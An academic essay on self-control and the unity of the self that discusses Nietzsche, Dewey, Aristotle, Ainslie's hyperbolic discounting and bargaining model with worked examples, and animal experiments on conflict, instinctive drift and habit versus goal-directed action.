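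Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's ‘Theory’ of the Drives*, denies that Nietzsche had a coherent theory to reconstruct. He finds four incompatible accounts of how drives relate to conscious deliberation: the drives overrule it, they secretly manipulate it, it causes nothing, or it is itself only the activity of the drives. The word "drive" covers fear, revenge and a liking for "gentle sunlight and little talking". Nietzsche also insists that nobody can know his own drives, yet he confidently diagnoses those of famous people. In one passage he invites people to tend their drives like a gardener, but in another he says that an intellect opposing a drive is merely the tool of another drive. Stern points out that this gardener would himself consist of drives.

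Katsafanas can explain some of the conflict. When Nietzsche writes that the will "no longer moves anything", Katsafanas takes him to be rejecting only a will that causes itself. But Stern points out that the same passage concludes that there are no mental causes at all, and he criticises Katsafanas for setting such statements aside. Stern seems right about the texts, which makes it doubtful that Nietzsche consistently held the vector model, though the model could still be true. More seriously, the model describes how motives combine in a single act but does not explain how they come to fit together over a lifetime.

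### Dewey on habits and the self

The American pragmatist John Dewey argues in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that habits "constitute the self" and are also what people mean by the will, if the word means anything. He starts with bad habits because they are the hardest to mistake for tools. People think of typing as a skill they use when they need it, but nobody thinks of heavy drinking that way. A drinker whose habit overrides his resolutions describes it as an evil power that has overcome him, and says he never set out to become a drinker. Dewey attributes this description to self-love, and argues that the habit has such a hold on us "because we are the habit".

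Dewey's view that bad habits are part of the self stops people from counting only the flattering parts of themselves as theirs. Frankfurt would disagree, because his unwilling addict disowns his craving. Dewey must therefore explain how the unwilling addict differs from the willing one. His best answer would be that they differ in their other habits. The unwilling addict may also be used to working hard and looking after his children, and the drug interferes with both. A person's endorsement of the motive she acts on would then depend on how far the rest of her character agrees with it.

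Dewey took his main argument against commands of the will from F. Matthias Alexander, a teacher of posture and movement. When someone tells a man who slouches to stand up straight, the man braces himself and briefly stands differently, but still badly. Because the new position feels strange, he assumes that it is correct. Dewey argues that the man cannot even form the right idea of standing straight, because only people who already stand well know what it is like. So an order from the will cannot help him, since only someone who has no need of the order could follow it properly.

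Dewey says the same about drinking. A drinker who keeps thinking about not drinking is thinking about drink, which sets off his habit. He needs another interest that leads him away from the habit without his having to fight it directly. Joan might join a choir that rehearses on Friday evenings.

The posture example is good evidence that direct commands often fail, but it does not show that resolutions are useless. Joan has to look for the choir, and she looks for it because she has resolved to stop drinking. Dewey accepts that a person must search for these intermediate steps. If so, a decision can start a change of habit, and Bratman's theory of planning describes that part of the process better than Dewey's does.

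Dewey next asks what makes many habits into one character. He first claims that a habit affects a person even when she is not visibly exercising it. People who can walk judge distances accordingly, even while sitting still. If each habit worked in isolation, conduct would be "an untied bundle" of separate acts, much like the heap of impulses that Korsgaard thought only a principle could unify. Dewey thinks habits modify one another because situations overlap. Joan is used to pleasing her friends, and she is trying to get used to staying sober. Parties call for both, so over time she may learn to please people by driving them home, and to turn down a drink so warmly that nobody minds. Dewey calls character "the interpenetration of habits" and thinks it is always incomplete. In a weak character, the habits alternate instead of modifying one another. Integration is "an achievement rather than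 a datum", which means that people have to build their unity.

Habits can also fail to combine into one self in people who seem stable. Dewey describes "pigeon-hole" minds, which apply one set of standards in science, another in religion and a third in politics. Bringing the standards together would be stressful, so these people keep them apart. Dewey thinks they manage this better in thought than in action, where the division still has effects. The causes are partly social. In a later chapter, Dewey observes that business, church, home and school each train people differently, so their habits end up "divided against one another".

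Dewey's account has an advantage over Korsgaard's in explaining inconsistency, because it suggests that inconsistency will appear between the settings that trained a person differently. It also avoids her difficulty about bad action. On his account, a boy whose family, friends and school all admired violence could grow up both cruel and well integrated.

### Who selects the training?

Training seems to need a trainer. Aristotle's lyre player has a teacher, and Aristotle says that legislators make citizens good by forming habits in them. If parents, lawmakers or an earlier self must decide what a person practises, the habit view may only relocate the central chooser.

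The objection fails when the trainer is another person. Joan's parents may have shaped her drives, but they do not choose among them at the party. Her parents were trained by their own parents, which starts a new regress, but this one is harmless. Parents can finish training their children years before those children train their own, whereas every inner chooser would have to decide before Joan could take or refuse one drink. Dewey thinks that habits originally developed out of instincts, so on his view the series does not need a first person who chose the training.

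Training can also improve without anyone knowing in advance what the result should be. Dewey considers a social version of the objection, which he calls a "vicious circle". Institutions form people's habits, and it seems that only people with different habits would change the institutions. One way out is to educate the young, whose habits are less fixed. Adults need only help children become more observant and flexible than the adults are themselves. They don't need a definite picture of a better society, and trying to impose one would probably replace one rigidity with another. The other way out is through the conflicting customs of a complex society. Nobody plans the conflict, but it gives people room to try something new.

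The case of an earlier self is harder for the habit view. When Joan joins the choir in order to drink less, she selects her own training. Dewey would say that she does so through habits she already has, such as keeping her promises and looking after her health. If so, a person whose habits all favoured drinking could not begin to reform herself without help from others or a lucky accident. This is bleak, but it may be true of some people. It also means that the habit view cannot fully explain a person's unity without including the people and circumstances that gave her the habits she now uses to train herself.

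### Can a habit respond to reasons?

Acting from habit can look mindless. A man used to giving money to beggars might drop a coin into the coffee of a stranger resting on a step. A generous man would notice that she was not begging. If character involves noticing such things, it seems to require more than habit.

Aristotle can reply that the practice he has in mind does not produce fixed responses. Virtue requires a person to feel fear, anger and pleasure at the right times and toward the right people. No rule can settle this in advance, so people must consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. But this reply concedes that practice is only part of a good upbringing. The right amount of a feeling is the amount that a person of practical wisdom would choose, and practical wisdom is an intellectual virtue, which Aristotle says comes mainly from teaching.

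For Dewey, a habit is an acquired sensitivity to certain kinds of situation, together with a way of responding to them. He denies that repetition is essential to it. A hot-tempered man may make only one murderous attack in his life, but it still comes from a habit of giving way to anger.

Dewey explains deliberation in the same terms. When habits and impulses conflict, they block one another and action stops. The person then tries out each course in imagination, which he calls a "dramatic rehearsal". Joan pictures herself accepting the wine, her friend smiling, and herself waking up the next morning. She pictures refusing it and her friend looking hurt. She pictures asking for help in the kitchen instead, where the two of them could talk. Each imagined outcome strengthens some of her inclinations and weakens others, until one course meets no more resistance and she acts. She had preferences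 all along, and choice gives her "a unified preference out of competing preferences".

A choice can be unreasonable on this account. Joan may become so absorbed in the thought of the wine that she chooses it without fairly comparing the alternatives. A reasonable choice gives each competing tendency some outlet, though perhaps in a changed form. In the kitchen, Joan's wish to please her friend becomes a wish for a proper conversation. Dewey identifies reason with this kind of harmony, not with a separate power that fights desire. Even the ability to stop and think comes from habit. He says a person needs other passions, such as sympathy, to check hatred, and needs curiosity and caution to keep sympathy from becoming sentimental.

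Part of this reply depends on Dewey's broad use of "habit", a word he admits he has stretched. If it covers nearly every acquired disposition, the claim that habits constitute the self comes close to saying that people learn their characters, which few would deny. But a Kantian would reject Dewey's further claim that reason results from practice and is not a power people already have and can call on at will.

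A follower of Watson would raise a different objection, that a harmonious choice can still be wrong. Joan might find a course that satisfied all her inclinations and still judge it wrong. Dewey could count that judgement as another tendency and say that she has not reached harmony until she satisfies it too. He would then have to explain why the judgement deserves more weight than an equally strong craving. He would probably answer that Joan considers more consequences and more of her other concerns when she makes the judgement. This is plausible, but it makes the judgement's authority depend on what Joan happens to care about.

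### Responsibility for a trained character

Aristotle argues that people are partly responsible for their characters, and he compares character to a thrown stone. A man cannot call the stone back, but he could have refrained from throwing it. Likewise, an unjust man cannot become just merely by wishing to, but he could once have avoided becoming unjust. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. He also considers the excuse that a man may simply be the kind who does not take care, and replies that the man became that kind by living carelessly.

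This reply works only if the man could have avoided his first careless acts. Aristotle himself says that the habits people form from youth make "all the difference", and children do not choose their upbringing. If Joan's parents gave her wine every evening from the age of twelve, they are responsible for the habit that formed.

Nietzsche abandons the demand that a person be ultimately responsible for what she is, because she would have to be the cause of herself, which he considers a contradiction. But he also rejects the idea of an "unfree will", and says that in real life there are only strong and weak wills. A person with a strong will can keep a commitment when tempted. Katsafanas argues that, for Nietzsche, an action is truly a person's own only if she approves of it and would still approve after learning which drives had really moved her. Having a dominant drive is not enough, because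 an alcoholic's craving may control everything he does without making his drinking more fully his own.

Suppose Joan refuses the wine, believing she does so for her health, and later realises that she did it mostly to enjoy feeling superior to her friends. The refusal was fully hers if she still approves of it as much as before, but not if her real motive disgusts her. This account of endorsement improves on Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, since a person can feel no inner conflict simply because she misunderstands her own motives. It also does not require a central chooser or any particular kind of upbringing.

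However, training can produce the approval too. A woman whose parents taught her from birth to obey might learn everything about how they did it and still be grateful to them, and she would pass the test. Katsafanas thinks that freedom in Nietzsche's sense requires more, since a free person investigates where her values came from and then assesses them by a standard, which he takes to be the will to power. That standard is hard to apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars disagree about whether the will to power is a principle of the whole universe or a claim about living things.

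The obedient woman is just as much of a problem for those who believe in a governing standpoint, since she would have to judge her upbringing by standards that it gave her. Dewey's account at least allows for differences of degree. He argues that even the best habits need revision, because people form them in one environment and then have to act in another. If Joan's parents had taught her to watch the consequences of her actions and change her ways accordingly, she could eventually correct some of their mistakes, which the obedient woman could do only if somebody ordered her to.

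## A mathematical model of self-control as bargaining over time

Dewey explained how habits come to modify one another, but not why a woman, Joan, can sincerely prefer sobriety in the morning and wine at night. George Ainslie explains this with a formula for how a reward's value depends on its delay. In his theory, everything a person can choose, including a resolution or a daydream, competes in an internal market solely on expected reward. By reward he means anything that makes the behaviour it follows more likely, so it need not be pleasant. He calls the competitors "interests". Joan's interest in drinking and her interest in sobriety are drives shaped by past rewards.

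Nobody runs this market, and the ego is the order that results from its bargaining, much as Adam Smith thought that trade produces an order no trader planned. People picture the ego as a king or a chief executive, but Ainslie points out that even real executives must persuade subordinates with motives of their own to accept their plans. Joan must likewise persuade herself on Friday night to follow any plan she made on Friday morning.

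In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso argue that incentives must share a single currency because nobody could choose between two incentives that could not be compared. This shows that Joan must be able to rank the wine against her friend's pleasure when she has to pick one, but not that her brain measures both on one scale. For the claim about her brain, they rely on studies of the brain's reward areas.

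### How delay changes preferences

People value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. Banks and most economists use an exponential curve, on which value falls by the same proportion for every extra day of delay:

V = A·e^(−kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures impatience, and V is the reward's value at the moment of choice. Ainslie argues that people and animals naturally follow a hyperbolic curve:

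V = A/(1 + kD)

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose a glass of wine is worth 55 to Joan as she drinks it, a clear head a day later is worth 100, and k is 1 per day. With the glass in her hand, the wine is worth 55 and the clear head only 100/2 = 50, so she drinks. Ten days earlier, the wine is worth 55/11 = 5.0 and the clear head 100/12 = 8.3, so she plans to stay sober. The two values are equal when the wine is a little over five hours away, so at nine in the morning, eleven hours before the party, she still prefers sobriety, by 40.7 to 37.7. Her preference reverses before the party, although she learns nothing new during the day and the calculation includes no surge of craving.

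An exponential discounter never changes her mind in this way. If k is 0.693 per day, value halves daily, and the clear head is again worth 50 when the wine is worth 55. The wine is worth 10 per cent more however far in advance she compares them, so she would plan to drink and would keep to that plan.

Real choices often reverse as the hyperbola predicts. Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* describes a demonstration Ainslie gives to audiences. Usually, more than half of the people say they would take $100 now over $200 in three years, but almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six, although the extra wait is three years in both cases. Ainslie and Monterosso cite a 1995 experiment with cash in which more than 90 per cent of participants switched to the larger, later sum as the delay to both sums increased.

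### Choosing in bundles

If Joan faces five such parties, five days apart, and must decide about all five at once, the value of each option is the sum of its discounted rewards.

| | Hyperbolic: wine | Hyperbolic: clear head | Exponential: wine | Exponential: clear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party, now | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| One party, ten days ahead | 5.0 | 8.3 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Five parties, starting now | 75.2 | 83.0 | 56.8 | 51.6 |

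With hyperbolic discounting, drinking wine at tonight's party is worth 5.0 more to Joan than staying sober, while staying sober at the four later parties is worth a total of 12.8 more than drinking. If she bundles the five choices together, the later ones, which she already judges in proportion because they are distant, outweigh tonight's.

The exponential curve gives no such benefit. For a party D days away, the wine is worth 55e^(−kD) and the clear head 100e^(−k(D+1)). Dividing the first by the second gives 0.55e^k, which does not depend on D. The ratio is therefore the same for every party, and also for the totals, however many parties Joan includes.

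Ainslie thinks philosophers since Aristotle have advised people to act on principle because a principle bundles many choices together. In his model, principles only make a person who discounts future rewards more patient, whereas Korsgaard thought a person needs them to be one agent at all.

### Why not drink just this once?

But nothing forces Joan to treat the five parties as a bundle. Her best plan, worth 88.0, is to drink tonight and abstain at the other four. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes the same conflict in a smoker who might pay to be sure of quitting for good but still strongly wants the next cigarette.

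Ainslie answers that Joan will not believe her own plan. The next party will look just like this one, so what she does tonight is evidence of what she will do then. If she drinks, she will have less reason to expect a sober month, and so less to lose by drinking at the next party. In effect she is choosing between 75.2 and 83.0. He calls this process recursive self-prediction, because her forecast of her own behaviour influences that behaviour.

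He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear of losing the other's cooperation later. Joan tonight and Joan next week are in a similar position. Each would like to drink while the other abstains, but tonight's Joan would rather both abstained than both drank.

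Monterosso and Ainslie use a thought experiment to isolate the role of expectation. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. So refusing it seems worthwhile only while her future smoking is in doubt.

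Suppose that Joan will either abstain at all four later parties or drink at all four. Drinking tonight is worth 5.0 more to her than refusing, and four sober parties are worth 12.8 more than four lapses. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if her later behavior is uncertain enough that refusing raises the chance of four sober parties by at least 39 percentage points. After the angel's announcement, refusing no longer raises that chance at all.

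Monterosso and Ainslie conclude that the cigarette matters as a precedent. This does not quite follow, because by fixing the future the angel also rules out physical effects on later smoking, such as a revived dependence on nicotine. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) cites better evidence from a 1977 experiment, in which alcoholics' craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they actually had. Dieters and smokers who lapse after a period of success also report suddenly losing confidence that they can resist next time.

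### Strength, resolute choice and habit

The best-known rival is the strength model of the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who compares self-control to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. Ainslie objects that something would have to direct the muscle. The model doesn't explain what makes it work against whatever the person most wants at the time, or why it couldn't work in favor of the temptation instead. The model also doesn't explain why someone can easily resist food but not cigarettes. These are good objections to a separate faculty of will. Tests of whether willpower runs down have produced unclear results, but the objections would hold even if the results were clearer.

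Other philosophers explain willpower by resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and does not reconsider it while she is tempted. Ainslie compares merely looking away from the temptation to holding one's breath. It may get someone through a moment of panic, but an addict's urge lasts for hours or days and forces her to reconsider. Looking away also cannot explain William James's observation that a person making such a choice keeps both alternatives in view even while giving one up. Ainslie notes that more careful versions of the theory don't rely on looking away alone. Bratman, for instance, appeals to how a planner expects to see her decision when the plan is finished, which is already a kind of self-prediction.

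By 2021 Ainslie distinguished *resolve*, the bargaining just described, from *suppression*, or looking away, which keeps a person from reweighing a temptation while she carries out an intention. He compares them to two ways a legislator can save an unpopular measure. She can attach it to a popular bill (resolve) or refuse to let her opponents speak while she holds the floor (suppression). Suppression takes effort and soon fails without resolve, but resolve can be effortless when a person is sure of keeping it. For example, Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke that day, though they have strong urges on other days.

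This also gives Ainslie a reply to anyone who attributes self-control to habit. He thinks that a "good habit", such as running every morning, results from successful bargaining rather than being a separate method of self-control. His evidence is that missing a run because of a storm does no damage, but a few missed runs without an excuse can ruin years of practice. If repetition alone sustained the habit, the excuse would not matter. A person who usually dresses in a certain order can change it any day without feeling that she has lost anything. Dewey could accept the running example, since he denied that repetition is essential to habit, but he would still need to explain why the runner cares about the excuse.

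### Tests with pigeons, rats and students

If animals discount hyperbolically, some of them should prevent their own later choices. Ainslie tested this in a 1974 experiment with ten pigeons, which he also discusses in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012). A pigeon got a little grain at once if it pecked a key, or more grain after a short wait if it didn't. Most of the birds nearly always pecked. But three of the ten learned to peck a different key earlier in the trial, which only kept the tempting option from appearing. An exponential discounter would have no reason to peck that key. The experiment therefore suggests that commitment doesn't require language or a concept of the self.

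Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling with college students, who chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount a week later. Some students made a separate choice each week for five weeks, while others chose once for all five. According to Ainslie, the second group chose the larger amounts substantially more often, and the effect was even greater when the reward was pizza. A third group chose weekly, but the experimenters suggested that their current choice might indicate their later ones. This group's self-control fell between that of the other two.

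In 2003, Ainslie and Monterosso reported a similar result in rats, which chose the larger, later reward more often when one choice settled three trials than when they chose on each trial. The rats were presumably not trying to please the experimenter. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, includes four bundling experiments, three of which showed the expected effect. Ainslie later wrote that the human results, with short series and small rewards, "have not been dramatic".

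The early experiments also failed to separate the effect of bundling from that of reward size, since a bundle of five rewards is larger than one reward and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this difference by dividing the same totals into instalments. They asked 252 American adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine parts, and adjusted the delay until the two options seemed equally good. People accepted longer delays when the money came in more parts, with the largest effect at nine. On average, their choices did not differ significantly from the predictions of summed hyperbolic curves, but the match was not close enough to pass a stricter test of equivalence.

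These results support the arithmetic of bundling better than they support bargaining. The experimenter tied the choices together for the rats and for the students who chose once. Joan has to do this herself, and only the students who heard the suggestion were in a position like hers. In 2019 two economists, Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann, tried to observe self-prediction directly. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks a week apart and forecast how much they would do. They showed little awareness that they could learn anything about their second performance from their first. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their forecasts as resolutions. His reply is reasonable, but the most important step in his theory still has mainly indirect support.

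### Does a prediction give Joan a reason?

In response to Ainslie's earlier work, Bratman objected that later selves cannot punish earlier ones, so there is no real prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie concedes that they cannot literally retaliate, but argues that they do not need to. He illustrates this with a game for a roomful of people who play in turn. Each player either takes a euro for herself or gives ten cents to everyone, herself included. Giving costs her 90 cents, so she gains only if it leads more than nine later players to give instead of taking the euro. If she takes the euro, later players have no reason to punish her, but they will expect less from the players after them and so be less willing to give.

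Scott-Kakures presses a deeper worry of Bratman's. If Joan reasons that she refused a drink yesterday and so will probably refuse one today, she seems to be predicting what she will do instead of deciding what to do. Ainslie can say that the prediction changes what she stands to gain, which is an ordinary reason to act. This reply seems right but incomplete, because on her first sober evening Joan has no record of refusing and so no evidence that she will stay sober. She might draw confidence from promises she has kept in other parts of her life.

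Scott-Kakures also notes that Ainslie explains a change of mind, whereas many philosophers wanted to explain how someone can drink *while* judging that she should not. Ainslie treats such a judgement as a weak personal rule, a bargaining move that failed. Watson would answer that Joan can judge the wine a mistake without making any bargaining move.

### Does the market need an observer?

It seems that someone must notice Joan's lapses and decide which of them count, so the model may still need a central chooser. Ainslie replies that adding up delayed rewards is part of how reward works, since even pigeons respond to such sums. Self-prediction can also be very simple. Charles Darwin observed that a man who gives way to violent gestures increases his rage. No central chooser inside the man has decided that he should get angrier.

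It is harder to explain how Joan settles whether her birthday counts as an exception. On Ainslie's account, the idea of an exception comes from her interest in drinking, and it succeeds if she can accept it without losing confidence in her rule. This requires a memory of her own conduct and some way of classifying it, but neither needs preferences of its own. The theory therefore needs only a limited observer, and avoids the regress of explaining one chooser's decisions by positing another.

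Several commentators on the 2021 article thought more was needed. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, asks how people pick the right form of willpower for each situation, and proposes that they have a skill for detecting when willpower is needed, choosing a tactic and monitoring the result. Ainslie accepts that people sometimes make such choices, but says that much self-management happens below that level, without deliberate action. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, observes that real markets are volatile and inefficient without regulation, and concludes that resolve "requires good government".

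In their commentary, Stephen Setman and Daniel Kelly propose that people first learned to track reputations and hold one another to promises, and later applied these practices to themselves. Joan might begin by telling her friends that she has stopped drinking, which would put her reputation at stake, and only later come to care about her record when nobody is watching. If they are right, the bargaining that makes her consistent is partly a product of social training.

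### Rival curves

Many economists prefer a formula from David Laibson that is easier to use in economic models. In it, a person discounts exponentially but also multiplies every delayed reward by a fraction, β. This formula can also account for Joan's change of mind and for why bundling helps, so neither result is evidence for one curve over the other. Ainslie relies instead on reversals in which both rewards are delayed. People who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often switched to the $100 when both payments were delayed by three more years. Laibson's formula predicts no reversal here, because neither reward in either pair is immediate.

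Some economists explain β as an effect of aroused appetite. Ainslie answers that people also procrastinate over dull tasks and buy houses against their better judgement, and buying a house takes longer than any arousal lasts. Arousal may still be a second cause of inconsistency. Monterosso, Ainslie's former co-author, imagines two people addicted to opioids who can order heroin for delivery in an hour. One is in withdrawal now, and the other knows that she will be in an hour. Ainslie's assumptions imply that both should be equally motivated to order, which is hard to believe. Ainslie largely grants that present appetite makes a prospect more powerful, and Monterosso thinks that the bargaining model could account for this kind of inconsistency with little change.

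Ross offers a third explanation, that animals which seem to dislike delay may instead dislike uncertainty. A bee that leaves a flower for a richer patch may meet a wasp there. Ainslie replies that people discount hyperbolically even when the questions describe the later reward as certain, but people may still doubt a reward that they are told is certain. Ainslie also acknowledges that in some studies exponential curves fit about half of adults' financial choices better than hyperbolic curves do. He thinks these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate, which is plausible but hard to test by studying only the adults.

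### The cost of rigid rules

Bargaining can make Joan too strict as well as too weak. Ainslie lists four harms of relying on it heavily or clumsily. If every glass is a test case, she can no longer enjoy or refuse one for its own sake. A single lapse can destroy her confidence and so cause more lapses. She has a motive not to notice her lapses. And she will tend to replace a subtle standard, such as drinking sensibly, with a crude one that she can check, such as never drinking before nine.

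A failure can also become a rule. A shy student who tries to speak in class and loses her nerve may conclude "I can't talk in class" and stop trying, because another failure would threaten her courage in other situations. Ainslie connects the extreme cases with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder and anorexia. Someone like this may be highly consistent over time and still feel trapped by her rules, so successful bargaining does not mean that she endorses them.

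### A model with an executive

Other economists include a central chooser in their models. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as three players: an executive called Ego, an impulsive sub-self called Hot, and a more far-sighted one called Cold. Ego wants to maximise a weighted average of Hot's and Cold's satisfaction, but it can only divide a budget between them, which could be money, time or attention. Hot and Cold then each buy some of a tempting good and some of an ordinary one. Because they share a body, both benefit from everything bought.

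In the worked example, Hot would ideally spend 70 per cent of the whole budget on the tempting good, and Cold 40 per cent. If Cold controls less than 30 per cent of the budget, Hot can still bring the total to its own ideal by buying less of the ordinary good. If Cold controls more than 60 per cent, it can reach its own ideal by buying less of the tempting good. Between these limits, Hot spends its entire share on the tempting good and Cold spends its entire share on the ordinary one.

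Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always chooses a division between the limits. This is because a small move away from Hot's ideal barely hurts Hot and noticeably helps Cold, and a small move away from Cold's ideal does the reverse. With equal weights, Ego gives Cold about 46 per cent of the budget, and the other 54 per cent goes on temptation. Neither sub-self gets the mixture it wanted. Each buys only one good, although it would have bought both if it had been in charge. An observer who saw only these purchases would think Hot and Cold more extreme than they are.

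The model is a proof from assumptions, and Liu and colleagues do not test it on people. It also describes a single round of choice, so it cannot represent a resolution that Joan makes in the morning and breaks at night. Ego escapes the regress because it has one aim and no conflicts of its own, but nothing in the model explains how it came to weigh Hot and Cold as it does. Ainslie's theory needs no such weights but is less precise, and he admits that it cannot derive a unique choice from a person's earlier incentives. Of two women with the same k and the same fondness for wine, one could drink at a party and the other abstain because of what each expected of herself.

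## Experiments on animals and recordings from their brains

Experimenters can control a rat's hunger, fears and past rewards far more closely than anyone could control Joan's. Animal experiments can therefore test fairly directly how far reward can bring competing drives into order, and recordings from animals' brains can help show whether some part of the brain does the choosing.

### What reward can and cannot reconcile

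In the 1940s, the American psychologist Neal Miller made rats want and fear the same place. A hungry rat first learned to run down an alley to get food, and then received an electric shock at the food. On later runs, the rat typically set off, slowed down and stopped partway, often moving back and forth around one spot.

Miller's explanation was that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow as the rat gets nearer, but avoidance grows faster. Judson Brown, who worked with him, tested this by harnessing rats and measuring how hard they pulled. Rats that had only found food at the end of the alley pulled toward it a little harder when close. Rats that had only received shocks there pulled away strongly when close and hardly at all when far off.

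Suppose that a rat d centimetres from food pulls toward it with a force of 60 − 0.1d grams and away from it with a force of 180 − 1.1d grams. Both forces are 48 grams at 120 centimetres. Fear is stronger than hunger closer to the food and weaker further away, so the rat keeps returning to that point. If greater hunger adds 20 grams to the forward pull at every distance, the balance point moves to 100 centimetres, where both forces are 70 grams. The hungrier rat gets nearer to the food and is in greater conflict there, but it still doesn't eat.

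The rat had learned from both reward and punishment, but it had not learned how to combine the two lessons, so it stalled. Miller's theory predicts a different result when an animal stands between two things it wants. A small step toward one makes that one more attractive and the other less so, so the animal keeps going. On this theory, rewarded drives should compete without deadlock as long as none of them involves fear.

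Even without fear, animals may fail to do what earns them food. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals commercially and had conditioned more than 6,000 individuals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe teaching pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with one food reward for every four or five coins. At first a pig would work quickly. Over weeks or months, it began to repeatedly drop the coin, push it along the ground and toss it in the air, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. One pig no longer earned enough food in a day. The problem appeared in one pig after another, and it got worse when the pigs were hungrier.

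A raccoon learned to pick up a single coin and, with some reluctance, drop it in a box. When it had to deposit two coins for one reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go, as a raccoon might when cleaning a crayfish. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", in which learned behaviour gives way to whatever the species naturally does to get food. They picked their examples from a larger number of failures and ran no controlled comparisons, so we can't tell from their paper how common the drift is. But it is hard to dismiss in the Brelands' pigs, which had already mastered their task before they began rooting, even though rooting took effort and lost them food.

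Ainslie's broad definition of reward allows rooting itself to count as rewarding to a pig. Rooting and the trained behaviour would then compete in the pig's internal market. But nobody would have known to count rooting as a reward before the pigs started doing it. The pig doesn't fit neatly with either Aristotle's untrainable stone or his trainable child, because it learned the new behaviour and then lost it while the training continued.

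Experiments on pigeons gave cleaner evidence. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins found that if a small disc lights up for a few seconds before each delivery of grain, pigeons start to peck it, though pecking has no effect on whether the grain comes. The following year, David and Harriet Williams changed the rule so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain, which meant a pigeon that never pecked would get grain every time. Many pigeons kept pecking and lost much of their food.

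The pecks may have had a hidden reward, since each one turned off the light, and a dark key had regularly come just before food. Later experiments gave conflicting results. In one, pecks cancelled the grain but left the key lit, and pigeons still pecked on between half and two-thirds of the trials. In another, seven of twelve pigeons never started pecking when pecks cancelled the grain, and three of four that had started stopped once their pecks no longer turned off the light immediately.

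*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, by Schwartz and Williams, reports an experiment in which each pigeon saw a red key on some trials, where pecking cancelled the grain, and a white key on others, where pecking made no difference. The experimenters matched how often grain came on the two kinds of trial. The birds were sensitive to losing grain by pecking the red key, but they did not stop pecking it. This failure differs from the impatience that Ainslie studied in pigeons, because here the peck brings no grain, early or late.

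The light and the coin may have had similar effects. Both regularly came before food, so classical conditioning could have led both to trigger the animal's natural behaviour toward food. On this reading, the two forms of conditioning had taught the pig incompatible things, and the classical one prevailed. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) explain such cases with a theory that they compare to natural selection. One set of principles describes the behaviour that an animal produces in a situation before any reward arrives. Reward then eliminates some of that behaviour and leaves the rest. If they are right, training can select only from what the animal already tends to do, and a signal for food can keep producing behaviour faster than the loss of food removes it. Aristotle and Dewey both allowed that training starts from natural capacities or instincts, and the pigs' behaviour shows that those instincts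 can return after the training has apparently succeeded.

### Habit and action guided by its outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, much as a person might pour a drink on getting home without craving one. These look the same from outside, so a devaluation test separates them by making the food unattractive while the lever is absent and then checking whether the rat still presses.

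In the usual version, which *Investigating habits* traces to an early experiment by the psychologist Christopher Adams, the rat eats the food and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Control animals get the food and the injection on separate days. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food. This is essential because the rat could otherwise learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without food, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad.

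Rats with moderate training press less than control animals. After long training, they often press as much as the controls, even though they would refuse the food if offered it. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed action and the second habit, a narrower use of the word than Dewey's.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, produced both goal-directed and habitual behaviour in mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. A press produced a drink only after a varying interval that averaged 30 seconds. Some mice trained on this schedule for two days and others for seven. Before one test, each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had been working for, and before another it drank its fill of the other flavour, to control for fullness. Mice trained for two days pressed much less after drinking the flavour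 they had worked for, while those trained for seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

In a second, harsher test, the drink came by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock, so the best policy was not to press. The mice with less training cut back their pressing, while the overtrained mice kept going and got fewer drinks. In further groups of mice, Manusky and colleagues used a virus and a drug to quieten cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habit. With this region quietened, overtrained mice behaved in both tests like mice with little training. Evidently, the extra days of practice had not erased their knowledge that pressing led to a particular drink.

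*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments that support the same conclusion without interfering with the brain. Once rats had formed a habit, either giving them an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test or moving them to a different chamber made them sensitive to devaluation again. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses goal-directed action in the place where the habit formed, but does not erase it. If Joan is like the rats, she might pour a drink without thinking in her own kitchen but notice in a rented cottage that she doesn't want one.

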